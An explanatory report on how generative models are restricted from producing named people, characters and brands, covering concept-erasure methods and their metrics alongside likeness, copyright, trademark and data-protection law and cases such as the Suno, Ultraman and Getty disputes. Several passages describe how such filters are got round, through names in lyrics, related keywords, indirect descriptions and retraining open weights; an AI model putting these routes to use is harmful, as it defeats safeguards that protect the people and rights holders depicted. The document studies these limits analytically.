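# Restricting what generative models produce about named people, characters and brands

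## What it means to restrict a named entity

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of text, images, video or music and use them to produce new material. Many can reproduce particular people, cartoon characters and branded products because the collections contain many examples labeled with their names. An entity restriction is any measure meant to stop a model from producing a particular person, character or brand (the target) while it keeps working for everything else. Some companies adopt restrictions voluntarily, and laws on likeness, copyright, trademark and personal data can require them.

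On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley's estate and the owners of rights in his music sued Suno, whose model turns a typed description into a finished song. The plaintiffs filed nearly 50 recorded examples, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). They want damages, an injunction against further infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. The Express Tribune (2026), in *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, reports that they also argue users can ask for Presley by name and get music with his vocal characteristics. Suno answers that it does not allow prompts for specific artists. No court has ruled on the dispute, and the reported demands do not specify a change to the model. If the plaintiffs win, Suno will need a way to stop producing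 Presley's voice while still producing other 1950s baritones.

### An individual and a category

Services already block nudity, but the same tools may not suit a named person such as Presley. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. For nudity, they removed four phrases, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". A detector then found 111 bare body parts in images from 4,703 test prompts, down from 743 before the change. Blocking nudity can also affect related images, such as swimwear and medical drawings, but a service can lose some of those without much complaint.

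For people, the same researchers listed 100 celebrities to remove and another 100 to keep. Bill Clinton is on the removal list and Bill Murray is not, though they share a first name and are both much-photographed American men of about the same age. Murray is very similar to the target, Clinton, but he is a retained concept, the term this report uses for something the model should still produce as before.

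*Erasing with Precision* (2025) compared eleven removal methods and found that proper nouns could often be removed with any of them, while common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes harder to remove. This is probably because few other requests depend on a full name. It is more difficult to remove a name without affecting similar entities, and then to repeat this for each additional name.

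A company can decide once what counts as nudity, but new people and brands to restrict keep turning up. By early September 2026, Suno already faced a suit by other musicians over their publicity rights, which Complete Music Update (2026) described as very different from earlier cases. Removing targets one after another as requests arrive is called sequential removal. Each new removal can damage retained concepts or undo earlier removals, and this damage is called interference.

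A person's likeness is also harder to define than their name. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews court cases about lookalikes and unauthorised portraits, starting with a French ruling of 1858. It concludes that no single feature makes a likeness, and that a likeness exists when a picture identifies someone well enough that viewers may wonder whether it is really that person. A model that ignores the word "Elvis" but still draws his face, quiff and white jumpsuit on request can still produce his likeness. A prompt that asks for those features without the name is an indirect description.

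### From a prompt to a picture, and from a name to a fact

Most experiments on removal use diffusion models, which build a picture out of random noise. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe the standard design in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures how the word is used. A separate network, the denoiser, predicts which part of the noise to subtract. It repeats this many times (Lu and colleagues used 50 steps) until a compressed picture remains, which a decoder expands into pixels.

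The prompt steers the denoiser through cross-attention. The network computes a query for each patch of the unfinished picture, and a key and a value for each word. The better a patch's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value goes into the patch, so a patch that is turning into a face can draw heavily on the word "Presley". The network computes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Two weight matrices produce the keys and values from the embeddings, and many removal methods rewrite these matrices.

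The encoder mixes information between words, however, so the rest of the prompt also carries some information about the celebrity. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. The early steps of generation produce a vague outline that could become anyone, and the person becomes recognizable only later. If a developer alters the early steps to remove the actor Paul Walker, images of other Pauls, such as Paul Wesley, can get worse too.

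How well a model can draw someone depends on how many pictures of that person it trained on. Bariach and colleagues explain that with enough pictures, it can place the person in new settings and styles, but with too few, its faces tend to look average or indistinct. Public figures are therefore the most exposed, because so many labelled pictures of them are online.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Training adjusted its weights until it tended to continue "Elvis Presley was born in" with "Tupelo", but it contains no separate record headed "Presley, Elvis". On the usual account, the name acts as a lookup key. Layers in the middle of the network add associated attributes, such as "singer" and "Tupelo", to the vector that stands for the name, and later layers copy the attribute the sentence calls for to the position where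 the next word is predicted. The same weights carry associations for many other people. The model may also use different weights to get from "the singer born in Tupelo in 1935" to the name than to get from the name to Tupelo, so a change that prevents one kind of recall can leave the other intact.

For image and video models, researchers use the term "concept erasure" for changing the model, or its generation process, so that it no longer produces the target. For language models, the usual term is "unlearning", which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Xie and colleagues stress that unlearning is meant to undo the influence of particular training examples, while erasure has the weaker aim of suppressing an ability.

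### Four places to put a restriction

Surveys of the field sort the methods in several ways. For a named entity, the most useful way is by where the restriction is located, because that largely determines who can apply it and who can remove it.

| Place | Who can apply it | Cost of one more name | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, before training | Small beforehand; a full retraining afterwards | Stays, unless someone trains the entity back in |
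| Weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | Minutes of preparation and a short training run, plus any interference | Stays, with the same exception |
| Prompt filter or rewriting | The company running the service | A list entry, with aliases and misspellings | Users can run the model without it |
| Output filter | The company running the service | A reference face, voice or logo, and a comparison with every output | Users can run the model without it |

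Leaving a person out of the training data is the most thorough option in principle, but it is the hardest to add once a model exists, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Lu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion, or about seventeen years on a single GPU. A developer is unlikely to retrain a model because one estate sends a letter, and would more plausibly collect names to exclude from the next model's training data.

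Filtering data is also less thorough in practice. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that naive filters often discard vast amounts of data and still leave some of the unwanted material behind. The nudity detector that found 743 body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 still found 586 in images from version 2.1, which its developer had trained from scratch on filtered data.

In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes that the company chose not to use artists' names in the labels on its training data. That would remove the link between a name and a voice, but not the voices in the recordings. According to Complete Music Update, the musicians in the earlier suit allege that Suno did pair names with recordings in training.

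Research has recently shifted to changing the finished model, as *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes. The usual approach gives the model a replacement concept to produce instead of the target. *SPEED* (2025) removes 100 celebrities, including Presley, and uses "person" as the replacement. These edits take little computing. Lu and colleagues needed eight generated images and 50 training steps per name, followed by a calculation that merges the separate edits. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) generates up to 200 images for a target, which takes about three minutes on one GPU, and then trains on them. However, according to Lu and colleagues, removing 100 names in sequence tends to make a model lose what it learned in earlier training, and removing them in parallel makes the edits interfere with each other.

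A weight edit is part of the model file, so it is copied along with the model. *AEGIS* (2026) counts this as the main advantage over filters, which depend on an external detector. However, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* describes edited models that still produce the target from some of the random noise patterns they start with, even without a trick in the prompt. The statement in *AEGIS* that such edits can "fundamentally remove" a concept is therefore too strong as a general claim. Some other erasure methods leave the weights alone and steer the denoising steps away from the target. These methods are part of the program that runs the model, so a user who has the code can switch them off.

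Prompt filters are the quickest to set up, and they can rewrite a request as well as refuse it. Shulman writes that when a prompt mentions an artist, Suno removes the name and redirects the request toward "descriptive musical characteristics". But a good enough description of Presley's singing is an indirect description of Presley. A filter also checks only the text that passes through it. According to *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026), a Korean article relaying Billboard's reporting, the Presley complaint alleges that as recently as October 2026, putting his name in the lyrics was enough to get an imitation. Suno says that it screens lyrics too, but for unauthorised use of artists' work, which is different from checking for a name.

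An output filter examines the finished text, image or recording, so in principle it can catch a likeness however the user asked for it. It needs a reference to compare against, and it has to distinguish the target from people who look or sound similar. Storing reference voices or faces also brings legal risk. Music Business Worldwide reports that the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery argue in their class action that Suno's stored measurements of singers' voices are "voiceprints" under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In his account, Shulman mentions screening uploaded audio and lyrics, but not checking finished songs for a known singer's voice.

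Both kinds of filter work only while users have to go through the company's own service. Publishing the model's weights lets users bypass the filters, and it also weakens the other two options. Bariach and colleagues describe techniques, such as DreamBooth and LoRA, that let users add a person to an open model from sample photographs. A developer can publish a model that doesn't produce Presley's likeness, but cannot stop users from training it to do so with photographs of him.

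### How researchers measure a removal

Later work on celebrities follows the method of Lu and colleagues, who prompt the edited model for pictures of each person by name and run an automatic celebrity detector on the results. Target accuracy is the share of pictures of removed people in which the detector still identifies the right person, so lower is better. Retained accuracy is the same share for the people who should stay, so higher is better.

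Two further measures show whether the restriction has damaged the model's other outputs. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, usually real photographs and generated ones. An image-recognition network converts each image into numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of those numbers. A lower FID is better. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text. A model called CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100.

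On 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34. After an earlier method, UCE, had removed 100 artists' styles, Lu and colleagues measured an FID of 77.72 and a CLIP score of 19.17, which indicate a badly damaged model. Small changes in these scores are much weaker evidence of damage, and some edited models had a better FID than the original. Neither measure would show that removing Bill Clinton had also removed Bill Murray.

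To get one number for both sides of the job, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of targets removed and the share of retained concepts still recognisable. This is the erase-and-retain score:

H = 2 / (1/(1 − t) + 1/r)

Here t is the target accuracy and r the retained accuracy, both as fractions. Suppose the detector still recognises 1% of the targets and 80% of the retained people. Then 1/(1 − t) is 1/0.99, or 1.010, and 1/r is 1/0.80, or 1.25. They add up to 2.260, so H is 2/2.260, or about 0.885.

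An ordinary average of 1 − t and r would give 0.5 to a model that produces nobody at all, which is too high. Such a model has removed every target (t = 0) but kept no one else (r = 0). Its harmonic mean H is 0, because 1/r grows without limit as r approaches 0. An unedited model scores almost as badly, because it has removed no one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has t = 0.9648 and r = 0.9388, which gives an H of 0.068.

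However, a single score can hide opposite failures. Lu and colleagues tested stripped-down versions of their own method. One left 68% of the targets recognisable and kept 85% of the people it was meant to retain, while another removed nearly every target but kept only 32% of the people it was meant to retain. Their scores were almost the same, at 0.467 and 0.487.

The score also doesn't measure what appears in the target's place. Some methods reach a low t because the edited model stops drawing faces when prompted with a removed name, so both Lu and colleagues and *Set You Straight* (2025) also report the share of images with a recognisable face. Because t is an average, a t of 0.01 across 100 targets could mean that each person still appears in one picture out of a hundred, or that the restriction works for 99 people and fails completely for one.

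Scores for the same method also vary between papers. *Set You Straight* reports t = 0.0587 and r = 0.8554 for SPEED, the method with Presley on its list, which gives an H of 0.896. *SELECT* (2025) also splits 200 celebrities into a removed and a retained group and uses the same formula, but reports 0.820 for SPEED with "a person" as the replacement. Since one method's score can differ by more than seven points between papers, a new method's lead of two or three points is weak evidence that it works better.

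## What laws and court cases require to be blocked

A company cannot tell from a good erase-and-retain score whether it has met a legal duty. Depending on the law, it may have to block a voice, a set of facts, a cartoon character or the shape of a bottle. Blocking a name helps a lot with some of these duties but hardly at all with others.

| Legal ground | What must not appear | Who may ask | Time to act | Is blocking the name enough? |
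|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness and voice | A recognisable face or voice, used without consent | The person, often also heirs or a record company | Usually no fixed number of days | No: the test is whether people recognise the person |
| Personal data (GDPR) | Information about an identifiable living person | That person | Normally one month | Partly: other details can identify someone too |
| Copyright | A character's distinctive appearance and traits | The owner or an exclusive licensee | No grace period for a direct infringer | No: copyright does not cover the name at all |
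| Trademark | A sign or product look that may mislead buyers | The owner of the mark | No grace period | Sometimes for a word, not for a logo or a shape |

### A face or voice under US state law

Most American claims over a likeness rest on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. California's statute covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness when someone knowingly uses them on products or in advertising. Federal courts applying California law have allowed claims beyond this list. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Bette Midler won the right to sue over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig and an evening gown beside a game-show board. The court let the show's hostess, Vanna White, sue, although the advertisement used neither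 her name nor her face. A list of blocked names would not have caught this indirect description of her.

Tennessee adapted its own statute to generative models with the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since 1 July 2024. The Act defines a voice as any sound that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether real or simulated. Anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation is liable. So is anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A company like Suno can argue that its general music generator has a different primary purpose, so the first kind of liability probably matters more to it.

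Under the act, the individual, the heirs or a record company with an exclusive contract can sue for an injunction or damages, but there is no notice procedure or deadline. The act exempts news and sports coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. It also exempts portrayals of a real person in a film, unless viewers would take the result for an authentic recording. The right lasts for ten years after death and then for as long as someone keeps using the person's identity commercially, so the identity of a singer who died in 1977 can still be protected.

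Musicians need this kind of law because copyright does not protect a voice. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording cannot object to a new recording that merely imitates its sound. Suno has answered the Presley estate's complaint about songs with a defence about prompts. If a court applies a definition like Tennessee's, Suno's name filter may help the company argue that it did not knowingly imitate anyone, but the court will look at the recordings to decide whether there was an imitation.

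Jason Isbell and David Lowery's class action against Suno invokes a duty that the company could not meet by restricting outputs. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a company to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. If the court accepts that Suno holds voiceprints, the violation took place when Suno collected them, regardless of what its model later generates.

### The NO FAKES bill

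Congress is considering a national right in the NO FAKES Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). The bill then went to the full Senate but is not law. The committee's version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers digital replicas, which it defines as new, computer-generated, highly realistic representations that are readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. That would include a convincing recording of Presley singing a song he never sang, whether or not anyone typed his name, but not a crude cartoon of him.

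Donaldson's summary has the bill making companies liable if they "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica. The text is narrower. It attaches liability to displaying a replica publicly, distributing it or otherwise making it available to the public, and generating one for a single user is not on the list. It also contains a safe harbour for general-purpose tools. The maker of a product that can produce replicas is not liable for other people's replicas unless the product fits one of three descriptions:

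- it is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people;
- it has little other commercial use;
- its maker, or someone working with its maker, promotes it for that purpose.

Developers would therefore not have to remove what a general image model has learned about anyone, but a service built and advertised to imitate one singer would need that singer's permission to operate.

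The bill mainly places duties on sites that host material, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes it as a removal duty for online platforms. After a valid notice, a site keeps its protection from liability if it removes the replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The notice has to identify the person and give enough information to find the material. Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also take down later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one piece of material. A newly generated picture of the same person has a different fingerprint, so the person would have to find it and send another notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is already federal law, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid notice to remove intimate images published without consent, including generated ones,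 as the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) explains.

The right would belong to every individual, famous or not, and would pass to heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that authorised public use of the voice or likeness continues. Having a recognisable recording on sale would count as such use. Estates of people who died long ago would have 90 days after the law takes effect to register, so Presley's could probably hold the right until 2047. The bill would not help the estate in its present suit, because the version introduced in May applied only to conduct after enactment. That version also preserved any claims over digital replicas that state law already allowed on 2 January 2025, which would include those under the ELVIS Act.

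### Denmark's likeness bill

The Danish government wants to add a similar right to the Copyright Act. It consulted on a first draft in the summer of 2025 and later notified a new version to the European Commission. That version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, set 1 July 2026 as the starting date and came with long official comments explaining the central terms. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it could take effect at the New Year.

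The draft's section 73a prohibits making realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without consent. An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with a genuine recording or picture. According to the comments, adding discreet fangs or elven ears may not be enough to prevent confusion, while neon green skin and pink eyes are a more obvious departure from reality. A computer-made portrait in the style of a painting is outside the ban because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Imitating a single feature can be enough if it identifies someone, and the comments give the example of a characteristic voice. The protection covers everyone, including foreigners, and lasts for 50 years after death.

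According to the comments, an imitation that plainly states that it is digital will not normally create the required confusion. A generator that stamped "AI-generated" across every picture of a real person would therefore be fairly safe in Denmark. The label would not help under the NO FAKES Act, an American bill that, as introduced, ruled out a disclaimer as a defence.

Like the American bill, the Danish draft regulates publication. Its section on performers also prohibits only making digital reproductions available to the public, although the IP Helpdesk says it protects performers against their "creation". The draft sets no deadline of its own. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that enforcement would use the EU Digital Services Act's procedures for illegal content, which the new right is meant to trigger. Under that act, a hosting service that learns of illegal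 material must act "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability. The affected person could also seek compensation in a civil court, but the general likeness right carries no criminal penalty.

The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, and it allows some uses in news reporting. The exemption for satire and criticism does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill keeps both the exemption and this limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

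### The dispute over free speech

Critics mainly object that such limits are vague. The Danish parliament's culture committee asked the minister in a written question (*Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*) about a warning from Justitia, a think tank that works on free speech. In its reply to the 2025 consultation, Justitia argued that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which leaves satirists unsure when they lose the exemption. The notified draft still uses the term. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. She told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she does not think a label at the end calling it satire would make that acceptable. The official comments are more reassuring to satirists than she is, since they treat an obvious or clearly marked caricature as lawful.

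Another criticism is that copyright is the wrong framework for a likeness right. The law professor Bernt Hugenholtz argued this during the consultation in August 2025, and the Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) takes up his argument in a question of October 2025. Copyright traditionally encourages people to share and exploit creative work through licences, whereas this right is supposed to stop sharing. The comments on the notified draft justify the choice by pointing out that the Copyright Act already governs much of the material from which people make imitations. They also say that a person may agree to transfer the right to use an imitation, which suits a film star better than someone who accepts an app's terms without reading them.

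In the United States, the argument is largely about who is harmed when a takedown decision is wrong. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, open-internet groups criticised earlier drafts because they gave people no formal way to contest the removal of their posts. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, supporters respond that the bill excludes uses protected by the First Amendment and that the 2026 version adds a counter-notice. The exclusions closely resemble Tennessee's and cover news, documentary, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, but never sexually explicit replicas. The bill as introduced also set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, including one whose sender had not considered in good faith whether an exclusion applied.

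These are real improvements, but the incentives still favour removal. As introduced, the bill made a platform liable for up to $750,000 per work if it had made no good-faith effort to comply, and $25,000 if it had. It set no comparable penalty for taking down a lawful parody. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but that provision would not help a platform that correctly recognised a realistic parody, because such a parody is still a digital replica. The person who posted the parody would need a notarised signature to object to its removal, and the platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it, which may be too late for satire about an election.

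Whether a picture is parody, news or deception depends on where and how someone publishes it, but a generator has to respond before it is published. If a company changes a model's weights so that users can't generate pictures of a politician, cartoonists lose that ability along with fraudsters. The company is free to do that, but neither the Danish draft nor the American bill requires it of a general-purpose model.

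### Facts about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which covers much more than a likeness. It includes any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a birthday, a criminal conviction or an invented scandal. According to the Danish comments, an imitation of someone's voice or appearance can also count as personal data. Under Article 17, only the person the data relates to, not a record company or estate, can demand erasure from the organisation that decides how and why to process the data. The organisation must erase the data without undue delay and report its actions within a month, or up to three months if requests are complex or numerous.

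To use the right, a person must show, for example, that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed them unlawfully, or that an objection to the processing outweighs the organisation's reasons for continuing. Article 17 does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, legal claims, certain public-interest tasks or research. A minister who wants a chatbot to stop mentioning a real resignation will probably fail, but a private citizen has a strong case if the chatbot falsely calls them a murderer.

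In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from the results for searches of a man's name. The newspaper pages stayed online, and other search terms could still lead to them. The ruling is a precedent for name filters, since a chatbot that declines to discuss a named person gives similar relief. But the GDPR also covers people who can be identified indirectly, so an answer about "the mayor who resigned in 2019" can be personal data even without a name. How much a filter achieves also depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data, which regulators and companies dispute.

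### Characters without their names

Copyright protects characters but not names or short phrases, so anyone may write the words "Darth Vader". In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, a US appeals court held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be consistent enough to be recognisable wherever it appears, and contain especially distinctive expression. Output that reproduces Darth Vader's black helmet, cape and audible breathing can therefore infringe even if it never names him. Protection can also cover one version of a character and not another. The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse has been free to use in the United States since 2024, but distinctive features of later versions remain protected. A filter on the name blocks both the free and the protected versions.

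The owner or an exclusive licensee can sue a direct infringer without sending a notice first. American fair use can protect criticism, news reporting, teaching and parody, but courts judge each use separately. European law has exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to take technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and to prohibit infringement in their terms of use.

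Courts in China have already examined how effective such measures must be. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about Ultraman, the silver and red giant from a Japanese television series. The defendant ran a website that generated pictures through another company's model, and a request for Ultraman returned images substantially similar to the original. The website began filtering keywords during the case, but when the court tested the filter, related words such as "Tiga", the name of one Ultraman, still produced the character. The court ordered further measures to ensure that users who enter Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way do not get pictures substantially similar to the protected ones. It also awarded 10,000 yuan, but refused to order the deletion of training data because the defendant had not trained the model.

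The Guangzhou standard requires more than a one-word blocklist but less than complete removal. Compliance depends on the pictures the service produces in normal use, so a user who works hard to devise a trick prompt probably does not put the company in breach. The court did not decide whether "a silver and red giant with glowing oval eyes" is an Ultraman-related prompt.

A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures, trained small add-on models of the character and shared them. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for assisting its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. The platform had not made the pictures, but the character was famous, the infringing models were easy to notice, and the platform could have taken reasonable steps against them. For companies that host open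 models, the ruling comes closer to requiring them to look for obvious infringements than the American bill does, which would require them to answer notices about replicas.

The same question is pending in Los Angeles. Disney and Universal sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios argue that Midjourney already uses technical measures against violence and nudity, so it could do the same for Shrek or Superman and has chosen not to. In its answer to Disney and Universal, Midjourney argues that its training is fair use and that its terms forbid users to infringe. It says that it acts on takedown notices, and that the studios did not use them to identify particular images. The company also argues that pictures of famous characters can be lawful, for instance as commentary or unsold fan art.

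The studios' comparison is good evidence that Midjourney could add a filter to its system, but weaker evidence that the filter would work, because blocking thousands of individual characters is a different task from blocking one category such as nudity. In an example from Warner's complaint, the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced recognisable DC heroes, although a keyword filter would have no character name to match. Midjourney's reliance on notices has a similar weakness, since a notice removes an existing picture but does not affect later ones.

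One American ruling suggests that output filters can help a developer's wider defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California found that training a language model on books was fair use. The judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and that the authors would have had a different case if such text had reached users. Midjourney's position is harder to defend on this point because the studios' complaints are largely about its outputs.

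### Signs and product designs

Trademark law usually restricts commercial uses of a sign that are likely to confuse buyers about who made or approved something. It also protects famous marks against uses that weaken or tarnish them. It can also cover trade dress, the look of a product that identifies its maker even without a logo. American law protects a product's design only with proof that buyers already associate it with one source, and it never protects functional features. News reporting, honest comparison and much parody are lawful, so a trademark owner cannot demand that a sign never appear. A filter that refuses every request containing a shoe company's name therefore blocks many harmless pictures, and it still allows pictures of shoes with the company's stripes.

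In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the English High Court found trademark infringement in a few examples from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Some versions had learned from so many watermarked stock photographs that they added the watermarks of Getty and its iStock brand to new pictures, though users had little reason to want them. The judge called the findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". For later versions, Getty had not shown that users in Britain saw the watermarks in ordinary use. Stability argued that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the output, but the judge disagreed because the company that trains a model controls which images it learns from. A prompt filter is nearly useless against this kind of infringement, but cleaning the training data or checking finished images for watermarks could prevent it.

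The case also shows that blocking prompts can end part of a dispute. Getty originally complained that particular outputs copied its photographs. It dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those outputs. The block gave Getty the relief it could have expected from the court on that claim.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. The judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an "infringing copy", because they do not store the photographs, and later allowed Getty to appeal. A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's language models did contain reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts could retrieve them. The English ruling lets a company deal with a protected character by controlling the model's outputs. If courts extend the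 Munich reasoning to pictures, a model that can draw the character on request may itself be an unlawful copy, and filtering its outputs would not end the infringement.

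## How a name is edited out of an image model, in theory

A company that wants to publish its model, or that faces a court ruling against the weights themselves, has to change the weights rather than rely on filters. In image models, researchers mostly change the cross-attention layers. The quickest method calculates new weights in under a minute from a list of names, without any training or example images. The same mathematics explains why removing one name can damage similar ones.

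### Where a name enters the picture

Cross-attention turns each word's embedding c into a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) edit W_k and W_v because this is where the model gives words their visual meaning. If a developer changes both matrices so that "Bill Clinton" yields the keys and values that "a person" used to yield, the denoiser draws a generic person, though the embeddings of the other words may still carry traces of Clinton. The embeddings stay the same throughout generation, so the change takes effect at every denoising step.

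However, each matrix multiplies every embedding, so an edit that changes the output for Clinton also changes the output for similar embeddings.

### Fine-tuning, the earlier route

The methods of early 2023 changed the model's weights by further training. One of them, ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), uses a frozen copy of the model to guide the training. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, the copy predicts the noise in an unfinished picture twice, once with the target's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is the name's contribution. The model is then trained to respond to the name with the no-prompt prediction minus η times this difference, where η sets the strength, so the name steers the picture away from the target. Concept ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, trains the model to respond to the target's name as it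 would to a replacement concept. Both methods need more training for each new name. In timings from *SPEED*, concept ablation took 900 seconds to remove ten celebrities, while Gandikota and colleagues' method took 1.5 seconds.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him while barely affecting other painters' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and removes the style whether or not the prompt names him, but it changes other styles too. For nudity, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that training the other layers worked much better, because prompts can evoke nudity without naming it. A developer who wants to remove a celebrity therefore has to choose between an edit that depends on the prompt using the name and a broader one that does more damage to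 the model's other output.

### One equation for two aims

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), replaces the training with a calculation. Let W be either of the two matrices and D the change to it. Let t be a target's embedding, r the embedding of its replacement, and c the embedding of a retained concept. The first aim is that (W + D)t should equal Wr, the output that the replacement had before the edit. The second is that Dc should be zero, so that the retained concept's output stays where it was. A single D usually can't achieve both aims for a long list of names, so UCE finds the one that minimises the total squared error:

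Σ‖(W + D)tᵢ − Wrᵢ‖² + Σ‖Dcⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the targets and the second covers the retained concepts. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, and it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives:

D = W · Σ(rᵢ − tᵢ)tᵢᵀ · (Σtᵢtᵢᵀ + Σcⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A one-step formula like this is called a closed form. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes that it requires only the embeddings, so the developer doesn't have to generate any pictures. The developer also chooses the replacement. Gandikota and colleagues replaced a named artist with "art" and nudity with an empty prompt. Because the formula isn't tied to one model design, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline for newer image models.

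The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed embeddings together cover every dimension of the embedding space. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an embedding typically has 768 dimensions or more, so a list of a few dozen names is too short. UCE solves this by adding every coordinate axis to the retained list, which protects all directions a little. An earlier method, TIME, protected only the axes, so an edit that made the model draw doctors as women could do the same to teachers. UCE also lets the developer protect "teacher" by name.

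### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and W were the identity matrix, which returns every embedding unchanged. Let the target, Bill Clinton, be (1, 0), his neighbour, Bill Murray, be (0.8, 0.6), and the replacement, "a person", be (0, 1).

To send Clinton to (0, 1), the edit has to add (−1, 1) to his output. The smallest D that does this adds x · (−1, 1) to the output for any embedding (x, y). Murray's x is 0.8, so his output changes by 80% as much and becomes (0, 1.4). This has the same direction as "a person", so the edit has removed what made him different from a generic person. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes a similar fault in methods that delete the target's direction from the values. Those methods do not separate a person's identity from the visual structure that the person shares with others.

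Now suppose Murray has to stay fixed. The push is still (−1, 1), but its strength must be 1 for Clinton and 0 for Murray. In two dimensions, only x − (4/3)y meets both conditions. This edit is 1.67 times as large as the first, measured by the square root of the sum of D's squared entries. It still replaces Clinton with a generic person, but it also gives "a person" a strength of −1.33. That moves the output for "a person" to (1.33, −0.33), only 14 degrees from Clinton's original output, so a prompt for a generic person now produces something close to Clinton.

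If the developer also protects "a person", the edit can no longer change Clinton. The embeddings of Murray and "a person" span the whole two-dimensional plane, so an edit that leaves both fixed leaves every embedding in it fixed. Each protected concept removes one dimension in which the edit can act, unless its embedding is a linear combination of those already protected.

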